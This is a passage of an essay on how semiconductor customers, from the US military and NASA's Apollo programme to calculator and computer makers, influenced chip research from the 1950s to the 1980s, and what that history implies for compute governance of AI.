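# How customer demand from chip buyers shaped semiconductor research, and what this means for compute governance

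## Who buys chips, and how buying affects research

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is an electronic circuit whose transistors and wiring are built on one small piece of semiconductor, nearly always silicon. Transistors are electrical switches, and a large modern chip holds tens of billions of them. Chips run phones, cars, missiles and the data centres that train artificial intelligence (AI). Companies, universities and governments have worked since the 1950s to make chips smaller, faster and cheaper. Much of the money for that work has come from customers, at first armed forces, then computer makers, phone makers, cloud companies and AI developers. It is harder to say how far these customers also steered the research, partly because most of them never deal with the researchers.

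### The supply chain

Making a chip takes a series of companies, each a customer of the one before it. AI accelerators, which are chips built mainly for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks, are an example. The Dutch company ASML sells lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC is a foundry, meaning it manufactures chips designed by others. Its customers include Nvidia, which designs accelerators but has no chip factory. Each accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data, from makers such as SK Hynix in South Korea. An assembler such as Dell or Foxconn builds the finished accelerators into servers. A cloud company buys the servers, and an AI developer rents time on them. Economists call the seller in each deal "upstream" and the buyer "downstream".

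One firm can play several roles in the industry. Samsung makes memory, runs a foundry, designs chips and sells phones. In the 1970s and 1980s, the leading companies normally designed, made, tested and sold their own chips (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026, *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*). The founding of TSMC in 1987 opened the way for "fabless" companies, which design chips and leave the manufacturing to a foundry. They now make up about 90 percent of semiconductor firms and earn a third of the industry's revenue.

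The supply chain has fewer suppliers further upstream. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Cloud services scored 1,410, and high-bandwidth memory, which three firms make, scored 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins logic and memory into a working accelerator, scored 8,100 because TSMC does about 90 percent of it. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, scored 10,000 because only ASML makes them.

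A cloud company that wants a different EUV machine has no supplier to turn to except ASML, and it isn't ASML's direct customer. It has to make its request through Nvidia and TSMC, which both have other customers to satisfy. TSMC also pools orders from many designers to fill its factories, and Goldberg and colleagues point out that such pooling pushes designs and processes toward a common standard. A buyer with unusual needs therefore has to ask for an exception to that standard.

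### What a buyer can change, and how

Chip buyers can influence some kinds of research much more easily than others. Research on transistors, the switches in a chip, and on the hundreds of manufacturing steps that put them on silicon often takes more than a decade to get from laboratory to factory. Foundries, memory makers and the universities they fund do most of it. Research on manufacturing equipment responds even more slowly to the final user, because several sales separate the user from the equipment maker. Research on chip architecture, the arrangement of transistors into arithmetic units, local memory and the connections between them, responds faster. Designers can have a new architecture made in an existing factory, so a customer's request can become a product within a few years.

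The remaining kind of research is on packaging and memory, which have become as important for AI as logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* tracks three critical inputs to an AI chip: advanced logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. A customer who wants more accelerators needs more of all three, and a shortage of any one gives its makers a reason to look for improvements.

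Buyers influence chip research in seven main ways. The simplest is to pay far above the going rate for the first working units, which sustains a technology while it is still too expensive for everyone else. A large order gives the maker a reason to build a production line and the practice to run it well. Sometimes the prospect of an order is enough to motivate research. Texas Instruments developed its integrated circuit largely with its own money, and *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) compares the hope of big government contracts to a prize.

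Buyers turn their problems into engineering targets by writing specifications for the chip, for example how much heat it must survive or how much power it may draw. Some buyers add a second-source rule, under which they won't adopt a chip unless a second manufacturer is licensed to make it. The rule is meant to protect them if a supplier fails, but it also obliges the inventor to pass working know-how to a competitor.

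A buyer that prepays for capacity not yet built, or takes equity in its supplier, carries part of the risk of the research. A joint roadmap is a published set of technical targets for coming generations of chips. It lets a machine maker begin work years ahead, on the assumption that chipmakers will be ready for the machine when it arrives. Shared expectations like these can strongly influence what the industry does. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the complexity of chips was growing exponentially. Khan (2017), in *Scaling Moore's Wall*, notes that scholars have come to regard "Moore's law" as a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the industry worked to keep true.

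A buyer can also design its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Google does this with its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), in partnership with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon does it with its Trainium chips. This gives the buyer direct control over the chip's architecture but not its transistors, since Google and Amazon still depend on TSMC's factories.

### The learning curve

Large orders matter partly because chips get cheaper with practice. Early in a product's life as many as 90 percent of the chips can be defective, and experience can bring this below 10 percent, according to Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. The usual formula is

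C(n) = C(1) × n^(log2 b)

Here C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b is the fraction of the cost that remains each time total output doubles. If the first unit costs $1,000 and b is 0.72, the second costs $720 and the fourth about $518. After ten doublings, the 1,024th unit costs $1,000 × 0.72^10, or about $37.

The curve is steep at first and almost flat later. An order for a thousand units brings the unit cost of a new part almost down to $37. If factories have already made a million, the same order lowers the unit cost by about 0.05%. A fairly small customer can therefore matter a great deal to a young technology but hardly at all to a mature one.

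The familiar value of 0.72 for semiconductors rests on weak evidence. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a 1974 magazine article and a US Commerce Department study that compared total output with average prices from 1964 to 1975 and controlled for nothing else. Prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to costs. Irwin and Klenow made their own estimate from quarterly company data on seven generations of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, from 1974 to 1992. They found that costs fell by about 20 percent per doubling, which makes b about 0.80. Goldberg and colleagues found a fall of about 22 percent in data from 2004 to 2019. A typical b is thus closer to 0.8 than to 0.72, and the gap compounds. After ten doublings, the $1,000 part costs $107 at 0.80, nearly three times as much as at 0.72.

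Making chips more cheaply is also different from doing new research. Irwin and Klenow found no significant carry-over of learning from one generation to the next in five of the seven DRAM generations, so a huge order for one memory chip would have done little to prepare its maker for the next. Goldberg and colleagues, however, find that learning carries over between technologies within a foundry. Foundries may differ from memory plants in this respect, or the industry may have changed in between.

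An order also helps the supplier's rivals, though less. In Irwin and Klenow's data, a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from another firm making one more, and it learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers carry some of this knowledge between foundries, since fabless companies work with foundries in several countries.

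### Does demand cause invention?

Economists have long disagreed about whether inventions arise because customers are willing to pay for them, or whether science and engineering determine what is possible and customers choose from the results.

Schmookler (1962), in *Changes in Industry and in the State of Knowledge*, used a century of American railroad history to argue that demand drives invention. Railroad patents rose and fell with railroad investment, but their peaks and troughs generally came one to three years later. Even allowing for delays at the Patent Office, this made it unlikely that waves of invention had set off the waves of building. Schmookler also studied important inventions in railroading, farming, paper making and petroleum refining, and found no appreciable role for scientific discoveries in triggering them, although chemistry had made many of the paper and refining inventions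 possible.

In *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, Scherer (1982) found a weaker version of the pattern in patents from 443 large American corporations. Investment by an industry explained about 54 percent of the variation in the number of capital-goods inventions meant for that industry, compared with 85 to 92 percent in Schmookler's smaller sample. For inventions in industrial materials, the best measure of demand explained only about a fifth of the variation. According to Scherer, Schmookler had also come to accept that firms in some fields had more knowledge to draw on than firms in others. Electronics was one of those fields, which is a reason to be cautious about applying a lesson from railroads to chips.

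Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, raised a more basic objection. They reviewed studies that credited market demand with prompting innovations, and concluded that most had defined demand so broadly that it included quite different influences. If any need that an invention meets counts as demand for it, then every successful invention had demand behind it, and no evidence could count against the theory. People would have liked smaller and more reliable electronics in 1930 as much as in 1960, so that wish cannot explain why the integrated circuit arrived when it did. Mowery and Rosenberg held that both demand and supply were crucial, and objected to studies that looked at only one.

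Chipmakers also invented much of the machinery they used. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel 1988) examined 49 commercially successful innovations in machinery for making semiconductors and assembling circuit boards, and counted as the innovator whoever first had a machine working in commercial production. It distinguished users, here the chipmakers, who gain from using a new machine, from manufacturers, who gain from selling it. Of the 43 innovations with a clear source, users developed 29 (67 percent), equipment manufacturers nine, and the two together five. Users developed every machine that first made a process step commercially possible. In five of the 24 cases whose later history could be traced, a user then gave its design to an equipment maker along with a purchase order for copies.

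Customers like this are often what von Hippel calls lead users, who have a need before most of the market does and expect to gain a lot by meeting it. Among users of circuit board layout software, 87 percent of lead users had built their own system, compared with 1 percent of the rest.

Evidence about chipmakers buying machines doesn't readily extend to an air force or a phone company buying chips, though. Adams, Fontana and Malerba (2013), in *The magnitude of innovation by demand in a sectoral system*, studied patenting by companies that use chips. Companies whose main business was to use chips in other products or processes accounted for 52.5 percent of US patents on semiconductor devices from 1984 to 2003, and semiconductor firms for 37.5 percent. But ten companies, including IBM and Toshiba, held nearly half of the users' patents, and all ten had made chips themselves at some point in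 those years. Smaller users without factories also took out patents, but at much lower rates. Most of the inventing by chip buyers seems to have come from those that also made chips.

To show that a buyer influenced research, one has to know what the buyer asked for, what research changed, and whether the change would have happened anyway. After Mowery and Rosenberg's criticism, a vague wish doesn't count as asking; there should be an order, a price, a specification or a payment. Identifying what changed means finding out who did the work and when it first succeeded, as von Hippel did. Correlations like Schmookler's can't show whether a particular change would have happened anyway. The best evidence is a rival firm or another country that worked on the same problem without that buyer, but often there is none. The buyer may also have only brought the change forward by, say, five years, which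 is a real influence but a smaller one than sending research in a direction it would never have taken.

### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the supply, sale or use of computing power. A government might restrict who can buy accelerators, require cloud companies to report very large training runs, or call for chips with built-in features that help verify how their owners use them. The approach depends on some properties of computing power that Akimitsu cites from Sastry and colleagues (2024): it is detectable and quantifiable, sellers can deny it to particular users, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Concentration among suppliers gives governments a few places to apply a rule. Some of the proposed rules, however, need chips that do not exist yet, and somebody has to pay for the research and then buy the result. A few cloud companies and AI developers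 now buy a large share of the world's accelerators, so they are the obvious candidates. Seventy years of chip buying can help show whether customers of that size can get the research they ask for when the feature does nothing for their own products.

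## Missiles and spacecraft: the US government as first customer, 1950–1968

The US government was the first large customer for integrated circuits, and as late as 1964 it took about 85 percent of what American firms shipped. It had also spent the previous decade paying for research into smaller electronics, but those contracts failed to produce the integrated circuit. Companies invented it partly because they expected orders, and they learned to manufacture it by filling them.

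AT&T's Bell Telephone Laboratories wanted something more reliable than the relays and repeaters in its long-distance telephone network, and its physicists built the first transistor in 1947. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, notes that several histories found no evidence that military demand played a significant part. Bell's managers feared that the military might classify the device and keep it off the civilian market, so they told the military about it only a week before the public announcement. The Army was meanwhile funding similar work on germanium at Purdue University, and according to a recollection that Mowery quotes, the Purdue physicists were probably only six months behind. If that is right, the needs of the telephone network determined who invented the transistor but brought the invention forward by less than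 a year.

### What the armed forces needed

Military electronics in the early 1950s relied on vacuum tubes, which were bulky, fragile and short-lived. A 1952 study found that tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily. The problem grew with each generation of equipment. The B-58 bomber carried twelve times as many active electronic components as the wartime B-17, according to *Integrated Circuits Come of Age*, an official account published by Air Force Systems Command in 1965.

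More parts meant more breakdowns, because a single failed part or soldered joint could stop the whole system. Suppose a guidance set needs all 1,000 of its parts to work, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of surviving a mission. The set's chance is then 0.999^1,000, or about 37 percent. Better transistors helped, but the number of parts was rising too fast for them to solve the problem alone.

The services also needed electronics that tolerated heat, which favored silicon over germanium. Most early transistors were germanium, which was easier to purify and handled high frequencies better at room temperature. But germanium devices could not cover the temperature range that the military required. Texas Instruments set out to be the first company to offer the services a silicon transistor. It succeeded in 1954 and had the market to itself for three years. Its transistors were soon used in radar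 and missiles.

The industry made more germanium devices than silicon ones until 1966. Customers without the military's heat problem evidently had little reason to switch, so silicon is one of the clearer cases of a buyer changing what the industry worked on. Manufacturers later found that silicon was also much better for integrated circuits, because it readily forms an insulating layer of oxide. No buyer had asked for this advantage, and it would probably have led manufacturers to adopt silicon eventually, but by the time they discovered it, Texas Instruments and others already had years of practice with the material.

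In the middle and late 1950s, the military services paid on average about twice as much per device as private customers, although they also demanded higher quality. They also paid for production engineering. By 1953 the Defense Department was funding pilot transistor lines at five companies, and in 1956 the Army Signal Corps committed $14 million to improving transistor production at twelve. The Army paid for the engineering work, and the companies paid for the equipment and floor space.

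### The miniaturisation programmes

Each service also sponsored research on shrinking whole circuits, and each chose a different method. The Navy and the National Bureau of Standards spent about $5 million on Project Tinkertoy between 1950 and 1953. Its machines stacked electronic parts in tiers, joined them with vertical wires and put a vacuum tube on top. The machines worked, but new methods of producing transistors had made the project obsolete by the time it ended.

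The Army revived the stacked design with transistors in place of tubes. Its Micromodule Program cost $26 million between 1957 and 1963, most of it spent at the electronics company RCA. The modules were more reliable than other transistor circuits of the time, but they were still made of separate parts, and many of the failures occurred at the connections between them. The Navy and an Army fuze laboratory instead deposited resistors and capacitors as thin films on an inert plate, but they then had to attach the transistors one by one.

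The Air Force had the most ambitious idea, which it called molecular electronics. It wanted a single block of solid material to do the work of an entire circuit, without any region of the block corresponding to a particular resistor or transistor. Such a block would have few joints to fail, and the Air Force asked for at least ten times the reliability of existing components. But it had little idea how to make one. Scientists and a Defense Department advisory group severely criticized its first contract, signed with Westinghouse in April 1959, for relying on abstract requirements and not on scientific fact. Westinghouse did produce some working blocks, including an amplifier for a record player.

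By then Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments had found a less radical answer. He kept the ordinary components but made them all from the same semiconductor, and in September 1958 he had a working circuit on one bar of germanium. Fine gold wires, attached by hand, still connected its parts. In July 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor filed a patent application for a design without those wires. It relied on the planar process, developed by Jean Hoerni at Fairchild, which leaves a protective layer of oxide on the silicon. The oxide is an insulator, so metal lines on top of it can connect the transistors underneath, and a factory can print the whole circuit.

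Neither man had government research money. Even the Air Force's account, which gives its own managers much of the credit for the integrated circuit, acknowledges that Fairchild developed its circuits without government support. Slomovic quotes a 1977 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study, which concluded that almost none of the major semiconductor innovations had come directly from defence-sponsored projects.

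Both companies nevertheless knew that the armed services wanted small, reliable circuits. Richard Levin, an economist whose 1982 history Slomovic draws on, believed that Texas Instruments had only the military in mind when Kilby invented the integrated circuit. Mowery thinks the company also expected a commercial market in time. Either way, it could expect the military to buy circuits that worked, largely regardless of how they were made. To award research contracts, by contrast, officials had to choose a method before anyone knew which would work, and they did not choose Kilby's or Noyce's.

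Trying several approaches was still sensible, because nobody could have known in 1957 which would succeed. Slomovic adds that the amount and variety of military research showed companies how badly the services wanted a solution. If so, even the failed programmes were useful in making that demand clear, though Texas Instruments may already have known about it.

Government research money became more useful once there was an invention to develop. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design silicon circuits for particular functions. In 1961 the company built the Air Force a demonstration computer in which 587 integrated circuits did the work of 8,500 transistors and other parts, according to the Computer History Museum's *1962*.

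Government purchases also went to companies that research funding tended to miss. In 1959 newcomers to the industry, including Texas Instruments and Fairchild, made 63 percent of semiconductor sales but received 22 percent of federal research and development contracts for semiconductors. The other contracts went to established makers of electronic components, because officials favoured companies with a record in the older technology. Purchasing officers, by contrast, could test the products each company had to sell.

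### The Apollo guidance computer

In 1961 NASA asked MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory to design a computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Its designer, Eldon Hall, had already tried to buy integrated circuits for the Navy's Polaris missile. In 1959 the Navy had authorised an order for 64 of Kilby's circuits at $1,000 each, but Texas Instruments was building them by hand and did not deliver until 1962.

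EEJournal's *The First ICs on the Moon* gives the dates and prices of Hall's trial orders for Fairchild's circuits. On 27 February 1962 the laboratory ordered 100 circuits at $43.50 each, and Fairchild shipped them within days. In April it ordered 200 more at $29.10, and about five weeks later another 1,000. Hall's team worked out that a computer built from them would run two and a half times as fast as the existing design and be much smaller and lighter. NASA agreed to the change at the end of the year, and the team finished a prototype in early 1963. Rival computer companies objected that nobody had shown the new parts to be reliable.

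Hall responded by using one kind of circuit for all the computer's logic, a three-input NOR gate, which gives an output only when none of its inputs is on. Designers can build any logical function from these gates, although they may need a few more of them than if they had a choice of parts. The first version of the computer used about 4,100. Because every order was for the same simple part, several manufacturers could compete to make it, and the laboratory quickly built up a record of how it failed.

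Testing was the most demanding part of the specification. Hall (1965) explains in *A Case History of the AGC Integrated Logic Circuits* that the military's standard practice of testing small samples could not guarantee the failure rate Apollo needed. Testing every circuit wasn't enough either, because some defects took a long time to appear. The laboratory therefore judged whole shipments, typically of 2,000 to 5,000 gates. It inspected the circuits, ran them for 168 hours, put samples through cycles of heat and cold, and took apart the circuits that failed. It could reject a shipment for the kind of defect as well as the number, and it gave manufacturers the findings so that they could correct their processes.

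The results differed widely between suppliers. In the initial qualification tests, 5 percent of one manufacturer's gates failed, compared with 26 percent of another's and 58 percent of a third's. In use, the best manufacturer's gates failed at a rate of no more than 0.005 percent per thousand hours, compared with 1.8 percent for the worst. A year later the best manufacturer's rate had fallen to 0.0015 percent, while the other two had made no progress. Detailed feedback evidently helped only companies that could act on it, and the laboratory could use the tests to identify them.

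The orders also changed how Fairchild made its circuits. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) describes a shortage in 1963, when Fairchild could not keep up with Apollo's demand. Fairchild's process damaged the silicon by keeping it in a very hot furnace for a long time. Ed Porter, a technician, suggested epitaxy, a technique recently developed for transistors that grows layers of silicon on the wafer. The yield of good circuits rose more than 25-fold. Epitaxy also let Fairchild make smaller circuits that used less power, including a two-gate package used in the second version of the Apollo computer. Since the technique already existed, Fairchild would probably have adopted it before long, but the shortage gave it a reason to do so at once.

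Depending so heavily on one customer was risky. Apollo bought no three-input gates between June and October 1964, and the production line shut down. After it restarted, several shipments had unusually high failure rates until rapid reports from customers helped the manufacturer bring the rates back under control.

### Minuteman II

The other large order of 1962 was for the Air Force's Minuteman intercontinental missile. The Air Force wanted the missile to fly farther without carrying less or becoming less reliable. More powerful engines would have needed a costly development programme, so the remaining option was to make the electronics lighter. Autonetics, the division of North American Aviation that was developing the guidance system, considered thin films, micromodules and integrated circuits. It chose integrated circuits over the other two, which the government had spent years developing.

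Minuteman's designers had Texas Instruments design 22 custom circuits, rather than standardising on one part as Hall had. Westinghouse and the electronics company Clevite also developed circuits for the missile. By 1965 Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single consumer of integrated circuits. NASA had chosen a part from Fairchild's catalogue and put its effort into testing, while the Air Force's contractor had paid for designs that no one else had asked for. Both projects got electronics that worked, so the period's success did not depend on one way of buying chips.

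### The government's share of the market

Slomovic reproduces the figures for federal purchases of integrated circuits, which include purchases by NASA and several civilian agencies as well as the armed forces. The economist John Tilton estimated the federal amounts for 1962 to 1964.

| Year | Federal share | Shipments to the federal government ($ million) | Shipments to other customers ($ million) | Total US shipments ($ million) |
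|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1963 | 94% | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| 1964 | 85% | 35 | 6 | 41 |
| 1965 | 72% | 57 | 22 | 79 |
| 1966 | 53% | 78 | 70 | 148 |
| 1967 | 43% | 98 | 130 | 228 |
| 1968 | 37% | 115 | 197 | 312 |

The totals above can be used to check a well-known claim about Apollo's share of US integrated circuit production. Laws writes that the project consumed 60 percent in 1963, while EEJournal gives 40 percent "at one point", without a date. Apollo bought about 200,000 circuits for the first version of its computer, at an average of $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total. Even if all of them had arrived in 1963, they would have made up 25 to 38 percent of the year's $16 million, so 60 percent is too high as a share of the money.

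The 60 percent figure could still be right as a share of the number of circuits. If 200,000 circuits were 60 percent of the total, other customers bought about 133,000 and paid $75 to $90 apiece. Those prices are possible for custom or experimental parts, but the figure also requires Apollo to have made all its purchases within one year. EEJournal's 40 percent is easier to believe for some shorter period. Apollo was a very large customer on either figure, but the evidence does not establish the familiar claim that it bought most of the world's chips.

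### Why the purchases worked

Levin gave six reasons why government buying helped integrated circuits so much. Two were that high prices for the earliest units made the business worth entering, and that large orders gave manufacturers practice while the learning curve was still steep. Tilton estimated that the cost of early semiconductors fell by 20 to 30 percent each time output doubled. The prices Apollo paid also fell, though a drop from $43.50 to $29.10 in two months probably reflects Fairchild's pricing more than its experience.

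The government also made progress payments, which are instalments paid while the work is under way. These kept cash coming in and lowered the company's risk if the technology proved difficult. Military users reported in great detail on how the parts performed, much as Hall's laboratory did for Apollo. The Air Force's exacting requirements pushed engineers to attempt more than they otherwise would have.

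Levin's last reason was the second-source rule, which spread technical knowledge through the industry. Levin found that companies generally welcomed the rule. A young firm with a new product could reassure its customers by licensing it to a larger firm, or could earn money as another company's second source while it built its own market. But a licence or a purchase order did not give a manufacturer the skill to make the part. When Hall tried to qualify five more manufacturers of Fairchild's gate, only one, Transitron, delivered on time.

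It is difficult to say which of these reasons mattered most, because all six applied to the same companies in the same few years. The miniaturisation programmes offer a partial comparison. They also had exacting requirements, and the government carried the financial risk, but they lacked a working product that could earn high prices and large repeat orders. This suggests that price and volume mattered a great deal.

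### Whether private customers would have bought chips anyway

Apart from the government, there was hardly any market for integrated circuits on the terms available in the early 1960s. IBM, which in 1960 was the largest private customer of every major semiconductor company, considered integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers but decided against them. Other private buyers were also sceptical, and together they spent only about $1 million on integrated circuits in 1963.

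IBM's refusal is weaker evidence about what would have happened later. Fairchild put its circuits on sale in March 1961, before NASA gave MIT the Apollo contract, so at least one company was prepared to begin without a large order. Private purchases reached $22 million in 1965 and $197 million in 1968, but years of military and space production had made the parts cheaper and more reliable, so these purchases can't show how quickly the market would have grown by itself. EEJournal suggests that without Apollo the integrated circuit might have taken up to a decade longer to become the industry's standard component. That is a guess, and the evidence supports a delay of several years but probably not a longer one.

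Geoffrey Dummer of Britain's Royal Radar Establishment described a solid block of electronics without connecting wires in 1952, six years before Kilby built one, and by 1961 the British company Ferranti had a family of integrated circuits for the Royal Navy. But Britain was cutting back its missile programmes while the United States expanded its own. Mowery cites the economist Franco Malerba, who found that American support was much larger and paid mainly for development in companies. British and other European governments spent more of their money on research in public and university laboratories, which had little connection to commercial products. American manufacturers went on to dominate the world market despite Britain's early start. Britain also had a smaller computer industry, so military buying can't account for the whole difference.

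### More spending, less influence

Federal spending on integrated circuits rose nearly 29-fold between 1962 and 1968, but the government's influence over the companies that made them fell every year, because manufacturers decide what to develop next based on where they expect growth. The government accounted for $20 million of the $25 million growth in annual shipments between 1963 and 1964, but only $58 million of the $233 million growth between 1965 and 1968. By 1968 a company could ignore military requirements and still have most of the market to sell to, when in 1963 it would have had almost no customers.

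Meeting military requirements had also become less helpful for selling chips to other customers. The armed services wanted parts that could survive extreme temperatures and radiation, came with elaborate proof of reliability, and stayed in production for as long as a weapon was in use. Their orders rose and fell unpredictably. Computer makers wanted cheaper and faster parts every year. In the 1980s the Pentagon tried to regain its lead with its own large research programme, the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program. It produced no major advances, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025).

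Within three years of Apollo's first order, the leading manufacturers were short of capacity and had little interest in the programme's demanding tests. The second version of the Apollo computer needed about 800,000 of the two-gate circuits, four times as many packages as the first, but the computer maker Burroughs was by then planning to buy 20 million circuits of a newer type from Fairchild. NASA's contractor found a willing supplier in Philco, a pioneer of transistor manufacturing that the Ford Motor Company had bought in 1961 and that wanted to get back into the semiconductor business. Philco quoted the lowest price, set up a dedicated production line in Pennsylvania and paid Fairchild royalties under a licence.

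## Computer and calculator makers overtake the military, 1966–1990

In 1966 private customers spent almost as much on American integrated circuits as the federal government did, and from 1967 they spent more. According to figures in Slomovic, the government's yearly purchases of semiconductors of all kinds doubled from $258 million in 1960 to $536 million in 1977. But total shipments grew more than eightfold over the same period, so the government's share fell from 48 percent to 12 percent.

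Levin collected estimates of where American companies' semiconductors went, in percent of sales:

| Year | Computers | Consumer products | Industrial products | Military and aerospace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |
| 1968 | 35 | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| 1974 | 29 | 24 | 33 | 14 |
| 1979 | 30 | 28 | 37 | 10 |

The 1979 figures add up to 105 percent, so at least one is slightly too high. By the mid-1980s the military share was about 7 percent. Computer makers' share barely changed, while sales for calculators, watches, cars, and office and telephone equipment grew fastest. But the table leaves out companies that made chips for their own products. IBM alone made nearly 15 percent of the country's integrated circuits, and including such companies might raise computers' share to as much as 40 percent.

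Chipmakers had to win these customers over, since few engineers outside the defence industry knew how to design with integrated circuits. Khan describes a price war in the mid-1960s and a marketing campaign in which Fairchild published notes showing engineers how to build products around its parts. Chipmakers therefore created some of the new demand themselves.

### Density and the MOS transistor

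Makers of computers and calculators wanted as many functions as possible for each dollar, which chipmakers could provide by packing more transistors into less space. A factory processes a whole wafer of silicon at once, at roughly the same cost whether it holds a hundred chips or two hundred. Smaller chips are also less likely to contain a fatal defect. If defects fall at random, the fraction of good chips is about e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. With one fatal defect per square centimetre, about 37 percent of one-square-centimetre chips work. If engineers halve the chip's area without causing new defects, about 61 percent work and the wafer holds twice as many, so it yields about 3.3 times as many good chips.

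Until the mid-1960s, most research aimed to make individual transistors faster and more reliable. Khan sees Gordon Moore's 1965 article as a sign that the industry was turning to packing transistors more densely. This change favoured the metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS) transistor, in which a voltage on an electrode called the gate opens a path for current through the silicon beneath it. Early MOS transistors were much slower than the bipolar transistors then in use, but they were smaller, simpler to make, and fast enough for calculators.

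MOS circuits grew from less than 2 percent of American firms' integrated circuit sales in 1968 to more than 52 percent in 1978. In 1973 calculators accounted for 28 percent of MOS sales and memory for 23 percent. Bell Labs had built the MOS transistor in 1960, years before calculator makers had any use for it, so customer demand doesn't explain its invention. The new customers paid for later research, mostly on manufacturing. Intel, which Moore and Robert Noyce founded in 1968, released a memory chip in 1969 with gates made of silicon instead of aluminium. Because a silicon gate withstands the heat of later manufacturing steps, it can serve as the stencil for the regions on either side of it, so engineers no longer had to leave room for misalignment.

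In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to keep shrinking MOS transistors. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by k, and multiply the concentration of impurities in the silicon by k, then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. Each transistor switches k times as fast, and the chip gives off no more heat per unit area. If k is 1.4, density doubles and speed rises by 40 percent. MOS customers got both speed and density from the same research.

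It became hard for anyone to move the industry to a different technology. In 1967 IBM, the largest computer maker, began developing superconducting switches for circuits that would run faster and give off much less heat. When IBM cancelled the project in 1983, it still had technical problems to solve, and silicon had improved so much that little of the expected advantage remained.

### Busicom and the first microprocessor

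In 1969 the Japanese calculator company Busicom asked Intel to make chips for a new range of printing calculators. Busicom's engineers, including Masatoshi Shima, had planned a set of chips, each with a fixed task. Intel was a small memory company and did not have enough designers for so many different chips. Intel engineer Ted Hoff proposed a simple general-purpose processor that would follow instructions stored in a memory chip. Busicom could then make a different model of calculator by changing the stored program, without ordering new circuits.

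The resulting set had four kinds of chip. One held the program, another held the numbers in use, and a third connected the calculator's keyboard and printer. The fourth was the processor, the 4004. Federico Faggin designed it with Shima's help, and it had about 2,300 transistors. It worked on four bits at a time, enough for one decimal digit. To fit the processor into a cheap package with only 16 pins, Intel used the same four wires for addresses, instructions and data in turn. Sending an address took three ticks of the clock, fetching the instruction took two, and carrying it out took three. At 740,000 ticks a second, the eight ticks of a basic instruction took about 11 millionths of a second.

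Busicom paid $60,000 towards the chips' development and received exclusive rights to them. When competition forced calculator prices down in 1971, Busicom asked Intel to charge less for the chips. Intel agreed in return for the right to sell them for uses other than calculators, and it put the 4004 on general sale that November. Busicom had brought Intel the problem and done much of the design work, but Intel chose the solution and kept most of the benefit.

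The microprocessor would probably have arrived at about the same time without Busicom. Computer Terminal Corporation in Texas had asked both Intel and Texas Instruments to put the processor of its desktop terminal on one chip. Texas Instruments built a version in 1971, and Intel's went on sale in 1972 as the 8008, though Computer Terminal Corporation used neither. In 1970, engineers had completed a set of MOS chips that did comparable work in the flight computer of the Navy's F-14 fighter, with the processor's functions spread over several chips. The Navy did not let the designers publish the details until 1998, so their work had little chance to influence anyone else.

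### Memory and the three-year generation

Computer makers needed far more memory than logic, and in the 1960s they still built it from tiny magnetic rings threaded on wires. DRAM, which replaced the rings, stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep reading and rewriting it. Dennard had invented the simplest version, with one transistor per bit, in 1966. The first DRAM to sell widely followed from a customer's request. In 1969 the computer maker Honeywell asked Intel to build a memory chip around a three-transistor cell that Honeywell had developed. That chip worked poorly, and Intel designed another, the 1,024-bit 1103, which it offered to everyone in 1970.

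The 1103 was hard to make. Slomovic uses it as the example of a new product in a table of typical yields. About 70 percent of wafers survived processing, 20 percent of the chips on them passed the first electrical test, 85 percent of those survived assembly, and 75 percent of the finished parts passed the final test. That left about 9 good chips out of a possible 100. A typical mature circuit of another kind had a yield of 26 percent, and most of the difference came from the first electrical test. Better control of defects on the wafer was therefore the most valuable research a memory maker could do.

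Over the next 15 years manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a memory chip about every three years, reaching a million bits in the mid-1980s. Shrinking every dimension by 30 percent roughly halves the area of a memory cell, which accounts for one doubling. The other came from larger chips and more compact cell designs. A curve in Slomovic for 1973 to 1978 shows the price of a bit falling by 32 percent each time the total number of bits made doubled. That is steeper than the 20 percent fall in cost that Irwin and Klenow found within a single generation, partly because it includes the savings from moving to denser chips.

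DRAM set the pace of process research for the whole industry because it was a standard part. Computer makers could switch to whichever company sold bits most cheaply, so a manufacturer that was a year late with a generation missed the best prices. The chips were also good for testing a new process, because they repeat one small pattern thousands of times and engineers can use the address of a faulty bit to work out where to look for the defect. Price competition kept manufacturers on a three-year cycle without any customer having to specify it. Processors advanced more slowly, with a new generation about every five years, according to *DoD Silicon Investment Strategy* (1992), by the Pentagon's Advisory Group on Electron Devices.

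### Japan's computer makers

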